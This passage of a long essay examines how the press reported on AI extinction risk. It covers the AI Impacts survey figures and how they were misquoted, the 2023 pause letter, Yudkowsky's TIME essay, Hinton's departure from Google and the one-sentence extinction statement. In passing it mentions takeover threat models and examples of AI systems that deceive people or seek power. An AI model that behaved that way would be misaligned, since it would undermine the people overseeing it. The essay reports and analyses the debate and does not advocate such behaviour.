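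Hardly any of the quarrel concerned AI. The four claims Alexander chose to answer were about race, feminism, women in technology and his supposed links to right-wing figures. On race, he said the newspaper had made it look as if he shared the political scientist Charles Murray's views on race and intelligence, when he had once agreed with Murray about paying poor people a basic income.

Two of Aaronson's objections do concern AI. Metz called Yudkowsky a "self-described AI researcher", which is accurate enough about his lack of credentials, but he didn't mention that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety. Metz also wrote that the founders of DeepMind believed AI could end up "turning against humanity", and therefore felt they were among the few prepared to build it safely. Aaronson wanted them presented as the responsible voices in a mad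 rush for investment, which would have been as loaded as the original, in the opposite direction. Metz's finding that fear of AI was among the motives of people who built it is important. But the phrase "turning against" is misleading, and Urban had to correct the same idea about Turry.

Other bloggers mostly sided with Alexander on the article but disagreed with his belief that the newspaper was punishing him for embarrassing it. Slow Boring called the article terrible but found this explanation too conspiratorial. Noahpinion disputed Metz's picture of the blog's readers and of a technology industry full of right-wingers. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* pointed out that people were arguing about half a dozen separate questions. Someone could reasonably think, for example, both that it was right to reveal Alexander's name and that the article misrepresented the blog.

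The episode is a problem for the fidelity model. Metz had thousands of words, eight months and a source who answered his calls morning and night. Aaronson said that for each of his complaints, he had already told Metz what he wished the article had included. Vaughan's questions are about how much of a message a channel can carry, but Metz had his own story to tell, and more feedback from a source doesn't change that unless the reporter wants it to.

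One of Aaronson's readers recommended giving a journalist only one or two quotable remarks, so that the journalist has no others to choose from. Another said to treat an interview like a talk with the police unless the journalist comes through close and trusted friends, as Chivers had come through Crowley. A third thought Aaronson, a professor with tenure, had been irresponsible to send people to Metz who could lose their jobs. Aaronson had said at first that he would talk even to Metz again, but his readers changed his mind. He returned to the question two days later in a post titled "On standing up sans backbone" (Aaronson, 2021, *Archive for February, 2021*).

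### People or arguments

Some rationalists continued to talk to reporters. Marantz's New Yorker article *Among the AI Doomsayers* (2024) begins in the Berkeley home of the researcher Katja Grace and describes the friendships, dinners and quarrels of people who think AI may kill everyone. He contrasts them with the "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. It isn't known how he won their trust.

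Covarrubias (2024) recommended Marantz's article to effective altruists in a post titled *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, calling it "surprisingly good", honest, balanced and even funny. Crowley, who had helped Chivers and appeared in Marantz's article, was less satisfied. According to Covarrubias's summary of his published response, most of his concerns were about the article's focus on the people Marantz interviewed rather than on their ideas.

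Crowley has a point. Whether a reader finds the guests at a Berkeley dinner charming or peculiar is not evidence for or against their argument about whether a superintelligence would leave people enough to live on. Urban showed that a popular writer could explain the ideas to a large audience with hardly any people in the story.

Most readers can't check a theory of machine intelligence for themselves, and the character and record of its advocates are some evidence of whether it is right. By 2024 these advocates also had influence over companies and governments, which gave the public a reason to want to know about them whether or not they were right.

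Zack Davis, a rationalist blogger, made the best version of the complaint in August 2025, when he wrote to Metz, who was working on a book about the community. Davis said he expected neither agreement nor a puff piece, and that a story about technology workers with a shared ideology was legitimate. But he argued that Metz could not explain what these people did without understanding why they found the ideas convincing.

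Metz had often compared belief in the Singularity to religion. Davis replied that if this resemblance explained the movement, Kurzweil should have led it, since he offered immortality and a date for it. But Yudkowsky inspired the community Metz was writing about, and Davis thought this was because Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning seemed credible to people who already knew science and technology. The comparison with Kurzweil is a good test of the religious explanation but not a decisive one, because religions attract followers through fear as well as hope.

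Davis also objected to Metz's remark on a 2021 podcast that, because nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want". When a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of sun, it should be sunny about seven times in ten, and anyone can check. Extinction would happen only once, so nobody can check a forecast of it that way. Davis thought people should still give a probability of extinction, and that others could judge them by their forecasts on questions that do get answered. Metz had cited the need for plain language, and Davis answered that New York Times readers already understand weather forecasts and sports betting.

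Metz replied the next morning that Davis had explained his position well and he wanted to explain it to others. He added that other people's positions were "worth representing, too", and suggested a group discussion. When they met that October, Davis complained that Metz kept saying "I get it" when he plainly didn't. Metz said he meant he understood their stance.

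## The AI Impacts surveys and the extinction figure that newspapers quoted

Katja Grace, whose Berkeley home is the setting for the opening of Marantz's article, leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Since 2016 she has run four surveys that ask AI researchers, among many other things, how likely AI is to end in disaster. The 2022 survey, in which 162 people answered the relevant question, produced one of the best-known numbers in the debate. The popular version is that half of AI researchers give a 10 per cent or greater chance of human extinction.

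### The questionnaire

Grace's team looks for experts among people who have recently published research. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, that the invitation doesn't mention risk. The 2023 version described the topic as "the future of AI progress". The team also paid respondents, typically $50, so that people with no special interest in the subject would take part.

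AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth survey, which researchers answered in December 2024 but was released only in September 2026. The survey details in the last row below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Authors from | Replies | Response rate | Median chance that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment |
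|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 conferences | 352 | about 20% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2 conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 5 conferences, 1 journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | 5 conferences, 1 journal | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% |

For the oldest question about disaster, respondents are asked to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median (middle) answer for that outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and 5 per cent again in 2022 and 2023.

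"Extremely bad" could mean many things, so AI Impacts added two narrower questions to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and gave each to a random part of the sample. For one, respondents estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other was about the same outcome but named a more specific cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Neither question gave a date. AI Impacts asked people for their "current best guesses" and said in the introduction that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes.

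### The 2022 figure, step by step

AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. Of these, 149 answered the question about AI advances, with a median of 5 per cent. The question about loss of control had 162 answers with a median of 10 per cent, which means at least 81 people answered 10 per cent or more. The 10 per cent figure that newspapers quoted therefore comes from 22 per cent of the people who replied, or just under 4 per cent of those contacted.

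The 162 respondents disagreed widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean answer of 20.5 per cent, about twice the median, because some people gave very high numbers. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points.

The two medians are also inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely, yet its median was 10 per cent and the broader question's was 5. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be chance, because different people answered each question, or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a story more likely because its details sound typical. The medians were the same in 2023, when at least four times as many people answered each question, so chance is a poor explanation and naming a cause probably does raise people's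 estimates.

The median answer to the older question in 2022 was 5 per cent, yet 48 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. Both figures are right, because people answer in round numbers and few choose anything between 5 and 10. Suppose 48 people in 100 write 10 per cent or more and 52 write 5 per cent or less, many of them exactly 5, so that the median is 5. If three people change their answer from 5 to 10, the median becomes 10, and a newspaper could report that the risk had doubled.

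The popular claim also has support beyond those 162 people. In 2022, 559 people answered the older question, and nearly half of them gave a probability of 10 per cent or more. But they were assuming that the machines would exist, and they were estimating the chance of the worst outcome, of which extinction was only an example. A quarter of them put that chance at zero.

### From the survey to the newspapers

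In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two critics of the technology industry, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, used the figure in a New York Times essay. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10 per cent chance of a crash. They then reported that half of the more than 700 academics and researchers questioned in a survey had given a 10 per cent or greater chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

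The essay mentions disempowerment and keeps the "half" and the "or greater", while many later versions drop at least one of these. It omits that only 162 people answered the question, that the question was specifically about loss of control, and that a broader question in the same survey had a median half as high. The aeroplane comparison is a fair argument for caution, since nobody would board a plane whose engineers were so divided. However, aircraft engineers base such an estimate on test flights and the records of earlier aircraft, while the researchers were guessing about machines that didn't exist.

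The shorter popular sentence omits disempowerment and changes "half of those who answered" to "half of AI researchers". An accurate sentence need not be much longer: "About half the AI researchers who answered one survey question gave at least a 10 per cent chance that people would lose control of AI and die out or permanently lose power."

Reporters made new errors with the 2023 results. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median answer as a shared view. Its first sentence said the 5 per cent was the chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the median for the question about control was 10 per cent. VentureBeat reported that respondents had put the chance at 10 per cent or more, but 38 to 51 per cent of them had, depending on the question.

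BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributed a 5 per cent chance of extinction to "over 1,500" researchers. That number probably refers to the 57.8 per cent of respondents, about 1,560 people, who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Many of them put it much higher. TIME's 2024 profile of Grace correctly reported that a majority saw at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes".

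Grace and colleagues also slip at one point, writing that up to 51.4 per cent of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance, where their chart and abstract use 10 per cent or higher. The difference matters because so many respondents answered exactly 10 per cent.

### Objections, and what the 2023 survey changed

Most of the researchers Grace wrote to didn't reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Grace and colleagues correctly answer that a response rate of about 10 per cent is normal for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample.

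Grace's better argument, in the FAQ, is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. People with a strong interest in the subject therefore didn't create that figure. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and saw no systematic effect on replies, though she says this was not a careful experiment.

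None of this can show what the people who ignored the email believe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, raises a different possibility, that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The 2023 survey shows directly that about 1,560 of some 20,000 researchers contacted gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Any conclusion about the rest is an inference, though a reasonable one.

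Few people answered each extinction question in 2022 because the survey software chose at random who saw it. Some readers thought most people had skipped these questions, but in 2023 people answered, on average, 96 per cent of the questions they saw. The 162 people chosen at random are a fair but small sample of the 738 respondents. If half of them give 10 per cent or more, the usual margin of error on that share is about 8 percentage points either way, enough to move the median back to 5 per cent.

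The 2023 survey largely fixed this problem. It raised the number of respondents to 1,321 for the question about AI advances and 661 for the one about control, and gave 655 people a third version with a 100-year limit. The medians were 5, 10 and 5 per cent respectively. The popular sentence still held for loss of control, where 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, but its figure was too high for the other two wordings.

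Question wording is a more serious problem, and larger samples don't solve it. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave estimates almost a million times lower than the others did.

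Grace doubts that her respondents write 5 per cent when they mean something minuscule. She argues that somebody who believes the chance is one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, and people who have thought hard about the subject give figures similar to, or somewhat higher than, those from people who haven't. This is convincing on this point, but it doesn't rule out that many people have no settled number in mind and make one up when surveyed.

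AI researchers are not trained forecasters either. Breezyscroll quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that such polls "don't have a good track record". Grace and colleagues largely agree, writing that the predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth" and that when experts disagree this much, most of them must be wrong. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, favors the Forecasting Research Institute's panel because the institute asks about events that can be checked and then measures how accurate the forecasts were.

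Grace's defence is that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that some researchers are. This is a good defence because a survey is much better evidence of what researchers think than of what will happen.

### What Grace says about the attention

According to Grace, the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. AI Impacts' list of notable citations for the 2022 survey includes five items from The New York Times, two of them by the columnist Ezra Klein, and others from The Economist, Bloomberg, Politico and Vox. The 2022 survey had been out for months when the open letters of spring 2023 made editors want a figure to quote.

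Grace complains in the FAQ that misunderstandings have made people underrate her methods, and she accepts that the brief 2022 write-up may have been partly to blame. She also concedes that "risk of extinction" can mislead as a short name for the result, because the figure includes disempowerment. She included it to count any outcome that effectively ends humanity's story, even if some people survive. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 5 or 10 per cent is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and Grace thinks the share for extinction itself may be low.

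### The 2026 results

The fourth survey appeared in a month when newspapers were already carrying many warnings from people inside AI companies. Portfolio covered it with unusual care. Its teaser said that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10 per cent or more. The article gave the response rate, explained the wording and warned that the figures were guesses. It also noted that the answers were over 18 months old and that staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less, were probably underrepresented.

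Portfolio also reported that about 83 per cent of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers were evenly split on whether AI should develop faster or slower.

The median answer to the question about AI advances had risen from 5 to 10 per cent since 2023, but the mean had risen only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so much of the jump in the median may be due to respondents giving round numbers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gave both figures and said that they covered the permanent weakening of humanity as well as extinction. It used the survey as a broader check on interviews with a dozen current and former lab employees. AI Impacts was less careful in its own announcement, which called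 the survey of 1,580 people the largest "at the time", although it listed its survey of 2,778 people a few lines below.

By then, other 10 per cent figures were circulating. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that more than 270 experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without additional safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a financial loss of that size is far less severe than extinction.

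The figure in the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) comes from another estimate, by one Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The summary above the article attributes the figure to "researchers" and changes the period to "this decade", which would leave about four years.

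## The letters, the TIME essay and the front pages of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023. Two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training anything more powerful. By then, many newspaper readers had tried the technology themselves. Within three months, the danger of extinction had come up in the White House briefing room and appeared on the cover of TIME. Mentions of it often included the AI Impacts figure of 10 per cent.

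| Date in 2023 | Publication | Who chose the words | Who signed or spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 or 29 March | Letter calling for a six-month pause | Future of Life Institute staff, with outside advice | Over 30,000 people, including Musk, Bengio and Russell |
| 29 March | TIME essay calling for an indefinite ban | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky alone |
| 1 May | New York Times interview | Cade Metz | Geoffrey Hinton |
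| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 people, including Hinton and the heads of AI companies |
| Issue of 12 June | TIME cover, "The End of Humanity" | The magazine's editors | Nobody |

### A long letter and its signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if a pause can't happen quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules. The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It doesn't contain the word "extinction". It comes closest in a series of questions about propaganda, jobs, loss of control of civilisation and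 nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists interviews that the Cambridge centre's researchers gave to three BBC programmes when the letter came out. In one of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he had signed.

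The institute had put the letter under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media too early, and other people then added false names to the list of signatories. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions two of them, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Few people can have believed that Xi had signed, but LeCun was much more plausible because he had signed the institute's letter of January 2015. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some genuine signatories also walked back their positions. The institute answered that it had improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were now genuine, though this gave little assurance about the rest.

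Reports also differed on the number of signatures. On 31 March, Reuters put it at over 1,800, while Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put it at over 30,000. The smaller figure presumably covers names that the institute had checked, and the larger one everyone who had filled in the form. A reporter who used the larger figure would make the campaign look some 16 times as big. The institute also counted over 1,500 professors but did not give their fields.

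Critics questioned both the terms of the letter, which was about 600 words long, and the motives behind it. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but the letter doesn't propose one. Other people suspected Musk of trying to slow down a competitor. Max Tegmark called that "quite hilarious" and said Musk had played no part in the drafting. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting on gene-splicing as a precedent, and unlike the AI panel of 2009, which had copied only the meeting's symbolism, it also wanted to copy the halt in research.

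The institute wrote in March that its "central hope" was for the companies to take a pause, but they carried on. In September Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that the companies were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he had never expected the letter to stop them. It is possible to hope for a pause without expecting one, but knowing his expectation in March would have helped reporters decide whether to write about the pause or the publicity.

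### The authors in the first footnote

The letter opens by claiming that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and cites extensive research. A footnote lists 12 works in alphabetical order, starting with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and a colleague. *Stochastic Parrots* argues that a language model strings likely words together without understanding them, and that part of the harm comes from people mistaking the result for intelligence.

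Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported complaints from four people whose work the letter cited. Mitchell thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters. Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper arguing that AI already in use could affect decisions about nuclear war and climate change. She said AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those dangers worse.

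The headline slightly overstates the story. The four objectors had worked on two of the 12 items, and another cited author, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter. "Musk-backed" is fair, since Musk had signed and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million according to PC Gamer. But Reuters first called the foundation the institute's primary donor, then corrected that to "a major donor".

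Tegmark replied that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This is how academic citation works, and it answers the complaint that he had enlisted people in a campaign they disliked. It doesn't justify the footnote, though, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence. Dori-Hacohen argued that the risks don't depend on such intelligence, and *Stochastic Parrots* denies that language models have it. Both papers support "profound risks" but not the description of the machines. A newspaper that quoted them this way would have failed the second check, on keeping the source's conditions.

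Gebru and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors published a joint reply through DAIR (2023), a research institute she founded. They objected that "powerful digital minds" were imaginary and drew attention away from what companies were already doing. They also noted that another footnote gives eugenics as an example of something with "potentially catastrophic" effects, even though it has already been practised. Their account of the letter isn't quite accurate. They write that it "addresses none of the ongoing harms" and include synthetic media among those harms, but a few lines earlier they agree with the letter's proposal to watermark it. The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about present harms too and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive".

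### Air strikes on data centres

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published by TIME on 29 March, Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed the letter. He respected those who had, but thought the letter was "asking for too little" to solve the problem. It isn't clear whether he or the magazine proposed the essay. The essay appeared within a day of the letter, so he had probably seen the text in advance.

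Yudkowsky wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI, in anything like current circumstances, was that everyone on Earth would die. He therefore wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. Countries would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion that borrows the essay's title, reproduces the passage on enforcement. If intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a cluster, he wrote, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and that nuclear-armed allies would accept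 "some risk" of one.

DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication for people who run data centres, quoted Yudkowsky's TIME essay in its headline: "Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". Business Insider led with his demand to "shut it all down". Both reports are consistent with what the essay says.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* is more mixed. The headline follows from Yudkowsky's ranking, provided readers know that he expects the AI in question to kill everybody, which the article does tell them. But it also claims that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", and he had proposed no such threat. The nuclear risk he accepted was that a country might retaliate after an air strike. A picture of the fireball from the first atomic test appears above the article. To its credit,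 Vice printed nearly the whole passage, so an attentive reader could catch the mistake. It also objected that neither China nor the United States would let another country bomb its territory without going to war, which is a good objection and doesn't depend on the mistake.

Yudkowsky answered on Twitter, and LessWrong later carried a copy of the essay with his clarifications. He wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that a coalition should be ready to destroy the data centre even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He had spelled this out because laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and he thought a writer who proposes one should admit its possible consequences. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, so attacking a country that had not signed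 would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum had cited the same case, and another had replied that Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The essay's text supports Yudkowsky on nuclear strikes. But he ranked preventing nuclear war below preventing extinction by AI in the same sentence that called for a willingness to risk nuclear war, and even a reader on the forum could only "assume" what he meant. Another forum member thought the plan made sense if the chance of doom was above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" if it was below 20. A report on the proposed air strikes therefore has to include how sure Yudkowsky was of doom, because without that the proposal looks mad even on his own terms.

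One forum member tried the essay on four friends outside effective altruism. The first couldn't easily see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to defer to experts. The second found the essay overwrought and thought its argument had missing links. Yudkowsky had included the argument that an AI could kill people out of indifference. Four friends are too small a sample to prove much, but that argument seems easy to miss in an essay that also proposes bombing data centres.

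The essay reached the White House within a day. In The American Presidency Project's transcript of the 30 March briefing, a reporter (Peter Doocy of Fox News) brings up the pause letter and asks whether the government will regulate AI. He then tells the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that according to an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "literally everyone on Earth will die" unless there is an indefinite pause. "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asks, to laughter. Jean-Pierre repeats that there is "a comprehensive process in place."

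Neither of them mentioned air strikes. Doocy quoted the six words correctly, but he left out "most likely" and the condition that somebody first builds a superhumanly smart AI. He also asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky's essay had raised self-awareness as a separate moral problem, and his argument about extinction doesn't depend on it. On the forum, somebody compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television presenters fail to take an approaching comet seriously.

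### Hinton leaves Google

The next big story came on 1 May, when The New York Times published an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton told Cade Metz that he had resigned from Google and that part of him regretted his life's work. Metz was the reporter whose article on Slate Star Codex had so angered the rationalists. He had also written a book about the developers of neural networks in which Hinton was a central figure, so he was an obvious person for Hinton to talk to.

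Hinton had not signed the March letter because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he had left. He told Metz that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, which fits what he had said to Bostrom in 2015, and that he no longer thought so. Reporters had often quoted Hawking and Musk, whose expertise lay elsewhere. Hinton had spent decades on the technology and had good reason to be proud of it, so his change of mind was better evidence than their views. It also gave the story a timescale.

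Hinton wrote on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. In fact, he said, he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. His correction concerned the framing of the story more than its facts. An insider who breaks with his industry, which is how Markoff had presented Bill Joy in 2000, is a more exciting subject than a 75-year-old who retires and speaks his mind.

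### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should give reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Hinton.

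The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short on purpose. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the signatories didn't necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Hendrycks told The New York Times that they hadn't wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The newspaper ran its story on the day of release, so he had probably briefed it beforehand. The Future of Life Institute had brought together people with different fears in January 2015 by leaving extinction out of its letter, while the Center for AI Safety did so by leaving out nearly everything except extinction.

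This changed what reporters could write about. Much of the coverage in March was about the letter itself, including whether a pause would work, who had really signed and what Musk wanted. The statement has no deadline, remedy or footnotes to dispute, so reporters were left with the word "extinction" and the names, and the story became that the people who build AI think it might kill everyone. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, drew this contrast in Fortune within hours. His headline names Altman, and his article looks back to "That A.I. Open Letter", which Musk had signed. In March campaigners had asked the AI companies to stop, but now the heads of those companies were issuing the warning themselves.

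A commenter in *Statement on AI Extinction*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, had signed the pause letter but preferred parts of the new statement, because a shorter list of public figures is easier to verify and a simple sentence keeps the discussion on topic. The new signatories included David Chalmers, the philosopher who had spoken at the Singularity Summit. Politicians could also quote the sentence in full, as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did in a speech that September.

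A reporter can hardly misquote a text like this, and it contains no probability, date or mechanism to lose. But readers still want to know how extinction would come about, and for that reporters had to look elsewhere. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, reproduces a BBC News summary of dangers that the center had described:

- AI tools could help someone build chemical weapons.
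- AI-generated misinformation could destabilise society.
- A few people could gain control of AI and use it for surveillance and censorship.
- People could become dependent on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*.

The BBC's four points all come from the center's own examples, so the summary is accurate, but none of them is the argument from indifference. The summary also leaves out the center's examples of AI systems that deceive people or seek power, which are the ones that involve loss of control. Someone who read only the summary would know of several unpleasant futures but might wonder why hundreds of researchers had signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

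Doubters were easy to find too. The Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects scientists' comments for journalists, published *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. In it, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, said there was "no existential threat or any evidence for one" and blamed people for believing the hype.

Attention on this scale may not have moved the public much. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on existential risk has failed to produce sustained mobilisation. But they are arguing for a different message, and the statement's organisers had collected signatures from experts and executives, who are more useful for persuading governments than for getting people to protest.

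TIME followed with a cover, on its issue dated 12 June, that read "The End of Humanity", with the question "How real is the risk?" in smaller type. It is harder to fault than the magazine's 2011 cover on immortality, because the main phrase has no verb and so doesn't claim anything, and the question presents the risk as uncertain. But from across a shop, most people would see only the large type. At the end of May, TIME also published essays by two people who worried about AI, Hendrycks and Katja Grace of AI Impacts.

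### Who the British papers quoted

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, wrote her post to find out who had been speaking about existential risk in the British press. On 8 June 2023 she searched Nexis, a database of news articles, for "existential risk" with "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, and the number rose markedly from around 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the first in 2007, and she used these to trace the main speakers.

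The 2007 article was about a television series whose guests included Kurzweil and Bostrom. Kurzweil then disappears from Nerlich's British sample, while Bostrom remains throughout. Martin Rees and the new Cambridge centre dominate from 2012, and Musk appears regularly from 2015. Hinton and Altman become major figures only in 2023. For most of the period, British readers heard about the danger mainly from a philosopher, an astronomer and a businessman. Nerlich cites the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt as a rare exception. Shadbolt pointed out in 2015 that a program, like Ebola or HIV, can wreak havoc without being clever.

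Not everyone who was often quoted on existential risk predicted extinction. Rees told The Sunday Telegraph in 2022 that human stupidity was more likely to hurt us than artificial intelligence. In June 2023, five days after the 22-word statement, he said in The Independent that AI posed a threat on the scale of a pandemic but "won't herald the death of humanity".

Nerlich admits that her survey "only scratches the surface", and her results depend heavily on the search phrase. An article about human extinction doesn't turn up unless it contains the words "existential risk". Bostrom and Rees founded institutes to study existential risk, so they were bound to appear often. Kurzweil may have vanished because he talks about the Singularity instead. Nobody sorted the 2,000 articles, which could include passing mentions and several copies of one agency story, and Nerlich doesn't compare the rise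 with the growth in all articles about AI. She also writes that 2015 "began" with Hawking's open letter against autonomous weapons, which came out in July.

She ran the search in the week when many newspapers were reporting a warning about AI from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Clifford had said in a television interview that within two years AI could be powerful enough to kill "many humans, not all humans". He was talking about what the technology might make possible, such as people using it to carry out large cyberattacks or attacks with biological weapons. In a cartoon that Nerlich describes, a man in a pub has heard that AI "could kill humans within two years", and adds that at least we can stop worrying about climate change. The joke depends on everybody dying, but Clifford had expressly said "not all humans".

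## Grants that pay for journalism on AI

Open letters and magazine covers put extinction from AI in the news for a few weeks at a time. Following the subject between those periods takes a reporter who does little else, and many newsrooms can't afford one. Foundations had funded journalism on health and poverty for years before some donors to AI risk research began funding journalism on AI. These grants mostly pay for a reporter's time and leave the choice of story to an editor, though critics say they still affect what newspapers print.

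### A section inside Vox

Vox launched its Future Perfect section in October 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation had no special tie to effective altruism, but the section's editorial idea came from that movement. Its writers would choose subjects by how many lives were at stake and how much anyone could do to help, so the section gave malaria, factory farming and pandemics the space that other sections gave to the week's politics. Vox told readers that the section was editorially independent and that Vox's own journalists produced it.

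Dylan Matthews, one of the founding writers, had doubts about AI as a subject. He had left a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google worried that the movement cared too much about AI and too little about global poverty. Kelsey Piper, who had been active in effective altruism as a student at Stanford, took the danger from AI more seriously. In December 2018 she published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, a long explainer in question-and-answer form.

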